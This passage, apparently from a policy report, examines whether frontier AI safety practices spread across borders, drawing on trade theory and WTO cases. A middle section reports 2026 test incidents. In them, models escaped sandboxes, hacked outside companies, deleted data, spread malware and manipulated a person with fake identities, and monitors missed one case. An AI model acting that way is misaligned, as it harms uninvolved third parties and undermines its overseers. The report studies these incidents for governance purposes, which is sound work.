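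A positive link of this kind shows only that countries move together, which would also happen if they were copying one another's improvements. Davies and Vadlamannati infer a race to the bottom because average scores fell over the period, but scores could also fall if unions and officials became better at reporting abuses. Their model allows for a steady trend over time. When they allowed instead for separate shocks in each year, the result reversed, and a country appeared to raise its standards when others cut theirs. They attribute this to a bias in the method. Each country is left out of its own comparison group, so a strict country always faces a slightly laxer average than a lax country does. The bias is real, but their main finding still depends on how they model the trend.

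The two studies are compatible. A government could pass a better union law to satisfy customers abroad, then neglect to enforce it so that investors do not go elsewhere. The evidence for the first step is stronger. The link between customers' laws and exporters' laws held after controlling for yearly shocks, but neither study's finding about practice did.

Greenhill and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. They note that a labour law is in some ways closer to a product standard, because a campaigner or purchasing manager abroad can read it without inspecting a factory. If they are right, trade can spread the parts of a process standard that foreign buyers can see, while the rest depends on the exporting country's willingness to enforce it.

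## Which frontier AI safety practices are product attributes and which are production rules

Like labour rights, frontier safety frameworks combine parts that outsiders can see with parts that they cannot, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole framework is a product standard or a process standard. It is more useful to take the practices one at a time and ask four questions about each:

1. Does it leave a trace in the released model?
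2. Can a buyer or a foreign regulator check it from outside the company?
3. Can the developer follow it in one market and not in another?
4. Is its cost fixed for each model, or does it grow with sales? And does the developer pay in money, computing power or delay?

The question about traces comes from the definition of a process standard, but software complicates it. Most customers use a model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so they buy access to the model together with any filters the developer has put around it. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the weights. An output filter is therefore part of the product when a company sells online access, but not when it publishes the weights.

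Exclusion and certification both depend on what outsiders can check, and outsiders cannot always find a trace left in a model. If a saboteur has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a secret phrase, the flaw is in the weights, but a buyer would have to guess the phrase to discover it. Anyone can read a published safety report, even though publishing it does not change the model.

The questions about markets and costs concern what a company does elsewhere after it has had to comply in a strict market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the company has by then paid the fixed costs of compliance, so its decision depends largely on the extra cost of covering customers in other countries. They saw reasons to expect this extra cost to be small for AI, but gave content moderation as a cautionary example. Facebook reportedly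 had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators in 2021, and as long as people do the work, the number needed grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

Unlike the other burdens, delay directly helps competitors. A rich developer can easily afford a test that costs a few million dollars but may be very reluctant to let a rival launch first.

### Ten practices

The table applies these questions to ten practices, most of which appear in three developers' frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses nine safety practices, including provenance marks, which identify text or images as AI-made. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes at launch. The answers are judgements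 about the typical case.

| Practice | Trace in what is released | Can outsiders check it? | Can it differ by market? | Cost | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Mostly, by trying prompts | Yes, with more training and testing | Mostly fixed; computing power | Product attribute |
| Output filters | In the service, not the weights | Mostly, by trying prompts | Easily | Grows with use; computing power | Product attribute |
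| Provenance marks | In the output | Yes, with a working detector | Easily | Mostly fixed; money | Product attribute |
| Published system cards | None | Anyone can read them, few can verify them | Hardly, once public | Fixed; money | Production rule, partly visible |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Only in part | The tests no, their timing yes | Fixed; computing power and delay | Production rule |
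| Third-party testing | None | Yes, if the tester publishes | The tests no, their timing yes | Fixed; money and delay | Production rule, partly visible |
| Weight security | None | Only through audits | Hardly | Mostly fixed; money and slower research | Production rule |
| Internal-deployment controls | None | No | By workplace, not by place of sale | Grows with internal use; computing power and delay | Production rule |
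| Whistleblower protection | None | The policy yes, the practice rarely | By workplace, not by place of sale | Fixed and small; money | Production rule |
| Commitments to pause | None | The promise yes, its fulfilment rarely | A halt in training no, a late launch yes | Delay | Production rule |

Only three of the ten practices are product attributes. Output filters are the easiest of the three to vary by country. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and exempts some trusted users from them. A company that can exempt one approved laboratory from a filter can also switch it off for a whole country.

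Whistleblower protection, by contrast, is purely a production rule. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises to protect them from retaliation. Nothing in the product shows whether the company keeps that promise, just as nothing in a cut of meat shows whether the slaughterhouse gives its workers sick pay.

The three developers also differ in how they treat internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. People who use their chatbots would not notice these differences. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for models it releases to outsiders. For models that could greatly speed up AI research or act against their developer's intentions, it also requires safeguards when it judges an internal deployment to be high-risk. OpenAI covers internal use "in some cases",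 where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and misconduct by insiders.

Third-party testing can make hidden practices more visible, though the buyer then has to trust the tester. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also require a review, which may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and in a public review they can publish criticism if they protect confidential information. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds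 that Google's policy still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

Commitments to pause are probably the most burdensome promises in the table, and they have changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The 2026 policy makes the commitment depend on competitors. For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every rival that will soon have one has contained the risk. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic (2026) stresses that the company remains free to pause.

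Anthropic says that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Governments in Holzinger's prisoner's dilemma lower their standards for a similar reason. A pause costs the developer a great deal, and customers have no reason to reward it because the model they eventually receive looks the same.

### Testing a model and guarding its weights

A dangerous-capability test is hard to classify because it examines the product but is itself part of production. Whether a rule about dangerous capabilities is a product or process standard depends on how a government writes it. A ban on selling any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon would be a product standard, like a limit on tailpipe emissions, and a foreign laboratory could in principle enforce it by testing the model. A requirement that developers run such tests before release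 would be a process standard, because two models may be equally harmless even if only one developer ran the tests.

Enforcing the ban from outside would be difficult. A tester with an ordinary account has to get past the model's refusals and filters, so a failure to get dangerous help may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. OpenAI treats even its own one-time tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more.

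Testing at the point of sale would also come too late for some purposes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A foreign regulator that tested only models on sale could not have enforced that requirement for Astra, because it was not yet on sale.

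Whether foreigners can check a testing rule also depends on how specific it is. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must follow a set testing protocol. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, because the risks change quickly and developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices. This seems sensible for a government with access to the company, but a foreign government without that access could more easily ask for proof that a developer had followed a fixed protocol than judge whether it had been careful enough.

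OpenAI protects its weights by encrypting them, logging access to them and using controls such as approval by several people. These measures leave no trace in the product, just as the filters on a car factory's paint shop leave no trace in the cars. But a faulty paint-shop filter pollutes the air without changing the cars, while a theft of weights gives someone else the product itself without its output filters, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing. Weight security is therefore more like the locked store where a drug factory keeps its opioids. The lock doesn't change the pills, but if it breaks, people can obtain them without a prescription.

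Refusals and filters are product attributes, but their effectiveness depends on weight security, which is a production practice. A country that bans the sale of unfiltered models gains little if criminals can steal an unfiltered one from a developer abroad. The country's government therefore has a strong interest in the developer's security, but that doesn't make the security any easier for it to inspect.

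Developers depend on one another in the same way. Google notes that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It may also accept a model's security as adequate if it at least matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If those include rivals' models, weak security at other companies could lower Google's own standard.

### Safety rules built into tools

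Some parts of weight security could spread through traded equipment, as workplace safety rules do in Scharpf's machine-tool example. In 2024 Anthropic listed planned security controls that included hardware authentication devices, staff computers bought directly from vetted manufacturers, and software packages that carry a record of their origin. Suppliers can sell such products in many countries, so one country's strict rules could improve what developers elsewhere can buy. But the list also included separating sensitive information between groups of staff and requiring employee approval for access to the weights. These controls depend on how people work, so developers can't buy them from a supplier.

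A model is also a tool that other companies use in their own production. If the law makes a bank supervise its AI systems, the bank will prefer a model that is easy to supervise. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that developers of general-purpose models might want products built on their models to meet certain European requirements by default. A rule about the bank's process would then reach customers in other countries as a feature of the model.

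This mechanism works only if the developer sells the tool. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its own code and train its next model is like a machine-tool maker that builds a lathe for its own workshop. The lathe may be dangerous, but there is no customer to ask whether it meets the safety rules.

### One training run for every market

In the factory example, a company with plants in two countries could follow the local rule in each. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a frontier developer normally trains a model once and sells it in both countries. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while another copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

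Aviation law helps to show the difference. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of duplicates. Even if the design is sound, a factory can leave out a bolt. By contrast, copies of a model's weights are identical, so whatever a developer did or failed to do in training affects every customer.

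Whether a company will make two versions depends partly on how early in production the versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the beginning "early forking". A developer designs a system, gathers data, trains the model, perhaps fine-tunes it, tests it and puts it behind an interface. If a rule changes which data the developer may use, serving two markets differently could take two training runs, but one model can serve both if the rule changes only the interface.

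Siegmann and Anderljung give Tesla as an example of a late fork. To comply with revised driver-assistance rules in Europe, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI would be just as easy to confine to one region, because the developer only has to add a line of text. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected that telling European customers from others would be cheap. A developer could probably satisfy the law by checking the user's IP address.

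Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* puts more emphasis on code being more flexible than industrial processes. A company that sells software for assessing job applicants could follow EU rules for its European customers and ignore them elsewhere, which would be easier than building two conveyor belts in a factory. The main exception is a platform such as LinkedIn, where users in different countries belong to one network, so changes to how it recommends job candidates are hard to limit to one region. Siegmann and Anderljung agree about rules that require fundamental changes, but note that a platform could still add human oversight or filtering only in the EU.

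Both analyses concern the draft AI Act and mostly discuss particular uses of AI, such as hiring. For frontier models, the argument about flexible code is convincing when applied to filters and labels, but much weaker for anything that happens before or during training.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing power to answer requests, a fifth of it for customers in a market with strict safety rules. If those rules require a filter that adds 2% to computing costs, applying it to everyone costs $20 million a year. Applying it only in the strict market costs $4 million, plus perhaps $1 million to sort customers by country, which saves $15 million a year. Suppose instead that the rules require a set of capability tests that costs $20 million. The tests cost the same however many countries the model is sold in, so the developer saves nothing by treating them as a requirement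 for the strict market alone.

This is partly the opposite of what one would expect from the trade theory. A strict country can demand an output filter and check that it works, but the developer can easily limit the filter to that country. A capability test is harder to demand and check, but a single test covers the model in every market. Refusal training falls between the two. A developer could adjust the finished model to make a more permissive version for some countries, but it would then have to test and maintain both versions.

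A rule that delays a model's release may spread less completely than one that only costs the developer money. If a strict market requires three months of testing before sale, the developer can launch everywhere else immediately and enter the strict market three months later. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some companies might respond to EU rules by launching in other markets first. Customers elsewhere would still benefit from any fixes that followed the tests, but until then they would be using an untested model.

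Paperwork can vary by market even when the tests do not. OpenAI uses one framework to meet its duties in California and the EU, but makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the EU and a different company responsible in the United States. It promises to update a model's safety report if the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy or go beyond it.

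An indivisible training run helps production rules spread across one company's markets, but not from one company to another. A developer that does not sell in the strict market can ignore that market's testing rules, just as the foreign factory could ignore the paint-shop rule.

### Regulating the model or the developer

Since most of the practices in the table concern a company's conduct, some policy researchers argue that the law should regulate the developer instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, separate two choices that people often treat as one. Lawmakers have to choose both a trigger, which determines who must comply, and the duties that follow.

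California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a model-based trigger. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They suggest a trigger based on the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a wider range of thresholds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties or its impact, such as its number of commercial users.

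The case for placing the duties on developers is stronger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that lets a foreign power steal a valuable training method, fails to vet a new employee who turns out to be a saboteur, or quietly abolishes an internal safeguard. None of these failures is a property of a model. A company might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the staff and other systems involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, since a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. By contrast, a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory.

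The comparison with banks fits models that developers run on their own servers and can change at any time. It fits less well once a developer publishes the weights, because users can keep running the same copy whatever happens to the company.

Regulating developers would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Companies constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regular reports instead, with extra disclosures before major decisions. Anthropic already voluntarily promises a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model.

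Leicht adds in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules work poorly against harms that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, the harm came from many devices and apps spreading together, and no regulator could have prevented it by examining one of them. Product rules also don't cover models that developers use only internally. Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including developers, data and computing power, and accepts that looser control over outputs would allow some preventable harm.

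One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot. They are less confident about the objection that dangerous capabilities may become cheap. A small company could then build or modify a model capable of serious harm while spending far less than $1 billion. They think frontier developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

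Rules about a company's conduct can also be too detailed or too general. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) classifies the EU AI Act as process-based regulation and criticises it for specifying governance and oversight procedures too closely. The information that developers must give businesses using their models, by contrast, is generic. A developer can document known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model will differ between Frankfurt and London. Duties on developers would therefore need to be combined with rules on use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules have a place.

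The main obstacle to the spread of safety practices is that most rules on developers' conduct are process standards, which foreign governments would find hard to check. A regulator in Brussels would need a San Francisco company's cooperation, an auditor the regulator trusts, or help from American authorities to find out whether the company protects whistleblowers or monitors its unreleased models.

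## Harm from training and internal use, and the assumption that production harms stay local

A developer that is careless in testing or guarding its models may harm other countries, even if their governments cannot observe these practices. In that case, production harms do not stay local, and foreign governments have a reason to want stricter development rules whether or not their citizens buy the product.

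### Noise, acid rain and the ozone layer

Factory noise disturbs the people who live nearby, and their own government can order the owner to install quieter machines. Sulphur dioxide from a power station can drift across a border and come down as acid rain in another country, whose government has no authority over the station. Some industrial chemicals deplete the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light, including people in countries that never made or used the chemicals.

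Scharpf designed his theory of process standards for local harms such as noise, and left cross-border and global harms to a separate literature on when governments manage to cooperate. The distinction also had legal consequences in Europe, because the Maastricht Treaty allowed the European Community to regulate in many areas only where its members could not do so well enough themselves. Members could arguably handle local pollution on their own, so the European Commission became more cautious about proposing common rules simply to make competition fair. Denmark and Germany had championed this restriction, although they were among the most active supporters of European environmental policy.

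AI development can cause all three kinds of harm. Noise from a data centre's cooling fans bothers its neighbours. If criminals steal a model's weights and use the model in attacks, the victims may live anywhere. A model that gets out of its test environment can also enter computers in other countries. The nearest equivalent to ozone loss is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. If a company lost control of a very capable model it was using internally, the harm might reach everyone.

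Acid rain is an imperfect comparison because it follows the prevailing wind, so countries downwind know they are at risk, can measure the damage and have a lasting reason to press for cleaner power stations. Nobody knows beforehand which country's companies a stolen or escaped model will attack, and a government that faces a small, unpredictable share of the risk has less reason to put diplomatic effort into reducing it. Ozone loss could be measured, but estimates of the harm from losing control of an AI system rest largely on judgement, so governments can more easily disagree about how much a safeguard is worth.

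### Test models in outsiders' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases this search found, in which a Claude model had entered outsiders' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company came across in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, found no other case as serious, and assessed all four cases in September.

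All four happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. One victim was a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. The model copied the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case the model published malware that 15 outside systems ran, then used information from one of them to enter a security company's database. The other two cases were also break-ins at organisations unrelated to the tests. In July Anthropic did not disclose the victims' names or locations. Two of the three organisations it was then trying to contact had replied, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

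Irregular, the contractor in these tests, also worked for Meta and Google. *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), a CNN report, describes how Meta's Muse Spark model broke into an unnamed company after a similar error, and cites an earlier report that the model had changed something in the company's internal system. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. The models reportedly retrieved nothing, apparently after detecting that they were in the wrong place.

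Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its tests. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one agent that invented online identities to pressure a person into approving harmful code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A British agency was running American companies' models, so a rule that bound only the developers' own staff would not have covered these tests.

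A company could be harmed in these incidents without buying the model or even knowing it existed, and choosing a more careful supplier would not have protected it. It is less clear whether the harm crossed a national border, because the accounts of the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases do not include the victims' locations. But the models reached their targets over the internet and could have reached a company in another country just as easily.

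The cases are weaker evidence about the most serious risks. The developers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that released models normally have. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. None of the four involved stolen weights. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which a model reached the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw.

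Anthropic's view of its own cases became less favourable as it learned more. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' conduct. By September it had concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing that real systems were simulated. One model, built for internal research, had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. The July account was prompt and unusually detailed, but a foreign regulator who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

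Google told the public less. It learned of its incident at the end of July but did not think it required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the details in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said that "the model acted appropriately". That may be so, but it had still broken into three companies' systems. The victims of an escaped model may depend on the developer to tell them about the harm, unlike people downwind of a power station, who can measure the sulphur in their own rain.

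These harms arose from the dangerous-capability tests that safety frameworks call for. A law that requires more tests without saying how developers must contain them could therefore add to the harm it is meant to prevent. Contractors that work for several developers offer a partial remedy because they can spread safer practices, much as machine tools spread safety rules. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside testers who run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. If a testing firm improves its test environment to satisfy one client, its other clients may benefit too, wherever they are based.

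### Harm from a model at work inside the company

Internal deployment is riskier than an isolated test in some ways, because the company uses the model on its real systems. Bonifield, a technology reporter, describes a small accident at Meta. An engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted a reply without being asked, and its advice was wrong. For almost two hours, employees had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, so the damage seems to have stayed within the company, but the exposed data could have belonged to users in any country where Meta operates.

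More capable models could do more serious damage. A model that helps write a developer's security software might weaken the protection of the weights by mistake. Thieves might then take the weights, and a foreign regulator would have no product to examine. A model that helps train its successor might pass on a fault, which outsiders would encounter only when the successor went on sale. The regulator could then examine the successor, but it would still have to find the fault.

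In its September assessment, Anthropic judged its unreleased internal research model to be roughly as capable as Mythos 5, the most worrying of the models in the four incidents. In a simulation based on those incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour in real systems, but a company that uses models like these for its own work still needs reliable ways to stop them.

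Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the original incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the model's environment as simulated. Two companies could both truthfully say they monitor internal use and still provide very different levels of protection. Outsiders would struggle to tell them apart, and laws differ in whether they cover internal use.

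### Why the home state may require too little

Suppose a developer's home state is considering a rule that requires better monitoring of internal models. The monitoring would cost 40 and prevent expected harm of 100, of which 30 would fall on the home state and 70 on other countries. The world would gain a net 60, but the home state would pay 40 to avoid a loss of 30. It would be 10 worse off, so it has a reason not to adopt the rule.

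In general, a state that considers only its own interests will require a safeguard if its share of the harm exceeds the safeguard's cost divided by the total harm. In this example, the threshold is 40/100, or 40%. If a harm is purely local, like factory noise, the home state's share is 100%, so it will require any safeguard worth having. As the harm spreads more widely, the home state's share falls, and it will reject more safeguards that are worth having.

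The other countries would welcome the rule, but they have no product to stop at the border because the model is running inside a company abroad that may never sell it. They could threaten to restrict the developer's other products, much as carbon border charges and the ozone treaty's trade rules use market access to influence production elsewhere. They would then need a way to find out whether the monitoring had improved.

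The home state's decision changes if any of several assumptions changes:

| Situation | Cost to the home state | Harm it avoids | Its net gain | World's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 30 | −10 | 60 |
| Home state bears 45% of the harm | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Foreign customers pay 15 of the cost | 25 | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| A careless rival abroad would cause half the harm anyway | 40 | 15 | −25 | 10 |
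| Two states with similar developers both adopt the rule | 40 each | 60 each | 20 each | 120 |

A home state may well bear more than 30% of the harm. The developer's staff and offices are on its territory, and a hostile government that stole the weights might target it first. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries which drop AI safeguards to get ahead of their rivals make themselves less secure, because their lead is brief and their adversaries soon gain the same dangerous abilities. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On this view, a government that understood its own interests would regulate even if it did not care about foreigners.

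The rapid spread of AI abilities also supports the opposite conclusion. If a careless developer abroad will soon have a similar model, one country's safeguard prevents less harm, as in the fourth row of the table, and the home state loses 25 by acting alone. How much less harm it prevents depends on the safeguard. Properly containing a test protects the companies that the tested model might have attacked, whatever rivals do, but guarding the weights becomes less useful once thieves can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

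Governments also have to believe that the harm is large. Abiri describes officials who treat regulation mainly as a handicap in a race, including US Vice President J.D. Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. If a government estimates the total harm at 50 when it is 100, it will reject the safeguard in the example even if it expects to bear three-quarters of that harm itself.

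Developers have their own reasons to be careful. Stolen weights are a loss to the company that paid to train them, and a break-in at another firm brings investigations and bad publicity. Paganini (2026) relays Google's report that it had detected and blocked a growing number of attempts to copy its models' abilities by questioning them. Google also found that state-backed hackers had not breached frontier models. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet.

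But a developer weighs its own losses, which are only part of the total. If the company in the example expects to lose 12 from an accident, it will pay for a safeguard that costs 10 and refuse one that costs 40. This suggests companies will adopt cheap precautions without a law and resist expensive ones, especially those that would slow their research. Wanting to prevent a second accident also gives a developer little reason to tell the public about the first, as Google's silence suggests.

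Who pays for the safeguard also matters. A frontier developer sells worldwide, so if it can raise its prices, foreigners will bear part of the cost, just as they bear part of the harm. In the example, the home state breaks even when foreign customers pay 10 of the 40. Strong competition would make it harder to raise prices, because customers could switch to a developer whose government does not require the safeguard.

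### Agreement and free-riding

Global harm can also lead governments to an agreement. Suppose two states each host a similar developer, and an accident at either company would do 30 in harm to each state and 40 to the rest of the world. Neither state gains by adopting the safeguard alone, but if both adopt it, each pays 40 and avoids 60 in harm, as in the last row of the table. As in Holzinger's prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to cheat, so the agreement needs some way of checking what happens inside the companies. Anthropic, itself a developer, says it supports a similar arrangement, "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development".

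Countries without a frontier developer could pay for the safeguard instead. In the original example, the home state needs at least 10 in compensation. If a single neighbour bore all the foreign harm of 70, as a country downwind of a power station might, it would pay. But if ten countries bore 7 each, none would pay 10 alone to avoid a loss of 7. Two could pay 5 each and each be 2 better off, but the other eight would gain 7 each without paying, and every country would rather be one of the eight. This free-riding makes a harm that falls on everyone harder to bargain over than one that falls on a known neighbour.

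Experience in Europe suggests that payments can help but may not be enough. Scharpf expected poorer members of the European Community to accept strict production rules only if richer ones compensated them, and warned that even then governments might not apply the rules uniformly. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, thinks that countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonise their AI rules, but expects the high stakes and conflicting interests to push governments towards isolation. A club could be small because few countries host frontier developers, but it would do little to reduce the risk if one of those countries stayed out.

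## Import conditions on how goods are made, and their use as a model for AI

A club of countries with strict AI rules would have more influence over other countries if it could refuse their goods because of how their companies had developed AI. Stewart thought in 1993 that refusals based on production methods were probably illegal. The law has become more permissive since then, and several large markets now set conditions on how foreigners make steel, clear land or pick cotton. But governments still have to find out how goods were produced abroad, and exporting countries can retaliate.

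### Methods that leave no trace

Trade lawyers call ways of making goods "processes and production methods" (PPMs). A method is product-related if it leaves a physical trace in the good, as poor hygiene in a slaughterhouse may, and non-product-related if it does not. Oeschger and Bürgi Bonanomi, in *PPMs Are Back*, illustrate the second kind with palm oil, which is practically identical whether it comes from a sustainable plantation or from newly deforested land.

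The distinction became important because of how three articles of the GATT interact. Article III lets a country regulate what people sell on its territory, provided it treats imports no worse than "like" domestic products. Article XI prohibits import bans. Article XX excuses otherwise illegal measures that serve certain aims, such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. Its opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, denies that excuse to a country that discriminates arbitrarily or uses the aim as cover for protectionism.

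### From tuna to palm oil

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing boats used to net both. American law limited how many dolphins American boats could kill, and barred tuna from countries whose fleets killed them at more than 1.25 times the American rate. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel ruled against the United States. It held that Article III covered only rules about products "as such". Because the way a boat catches tuna does not change the tuna, the panel treated the measure as an import ban under Article XI. It also held that Article XX did not allow a country to protect animals outside its jurisdiction. A second panel ruled against the United States in 1994, after a European complaint. The GATT's members never adopted either report, so the rulings were not legally binding, but many lawyers took them as a statement of the law.

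The next big case concerned sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. As Chang (2005) explains, the United States required its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape the net. It also barred shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had taken over the GATT in 1995. In 1998 its Appellate Body, then the highest court in the system, held that a country could in principle make imports depend on the exporting country's policies. It reasoned that most of the exceptions in Article XX would otherwise be useless.

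The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law. It had demanded that exporting countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four complainants. It had also refused shrimp from boats that used the device if their home country lacked certification. American officials then began to accept comparably effective programmes. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001, so the ban stayed. The pressure also seems to have worked on at least one government, Thailand's, which made its trawlers use the devices in 1996, the same year it complained.

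In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of seal products, because much of its public considered the hunts cruel. It made exceptions for products from Inuit hunts and from small hunts meant to protect fish stocks. Canada and Norway complained. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, another of the aims in Article XX. But it found that the EU had applied its exceptions unfairly, since Inuit hunters in Greenland could use them much more easily than those in Canada. The EU tightened the exceptions and kept the ban. Public morals are a broad ground for refusing goods, because the importing country does not have to show that the product harms anyone within its borders.

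The palm-oil disputes tested a more complicated argument. When farmers grow crops for fuel, food production may move onto forest or peatland, and clearing that land releases carbon. The European Commission (2024) says that crop-based fuels can therefore increase emissions instead of reducing them. The EU decided that fuels from crops with a high risk of this effect would gradually stop counting towards its renewable-energy targets by 2030. Under its formula, only palm oil met the high-risk criteria. Indonesia brought a case in 2019 (DS593), and Malaysia did so in 2021 (DS600).

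In DS600 the WTO panel accepted the EU's aim, finding that the phase-out was necessary to protect life or health and related to the conservation of natural resources. But it ruled against the EU because officials had not reviewed the underlying data in time and the procedure for certifying individual producers as low-risk did not work properly. One panellist dissented, finding that the measure was a disguised restriction on trade and that its purpose was not exclusively legitimate. The panel in Indonesia's case reached the same main conclusions as the DS600 panel, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, and WTO members adopted its report in February 2025.

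Malaysia had also objected that the EU judged palm oil by worldwide figures, so a country that stopped its own growers from clearing forest would get no credit until growers everywhere did the same. Malaysia pointed out that the turtle ruling had required the United States to consider local conditions. The panel replied that the palm oil case was different because extra demand for a crop puts pressure on land wherever the crop grows.

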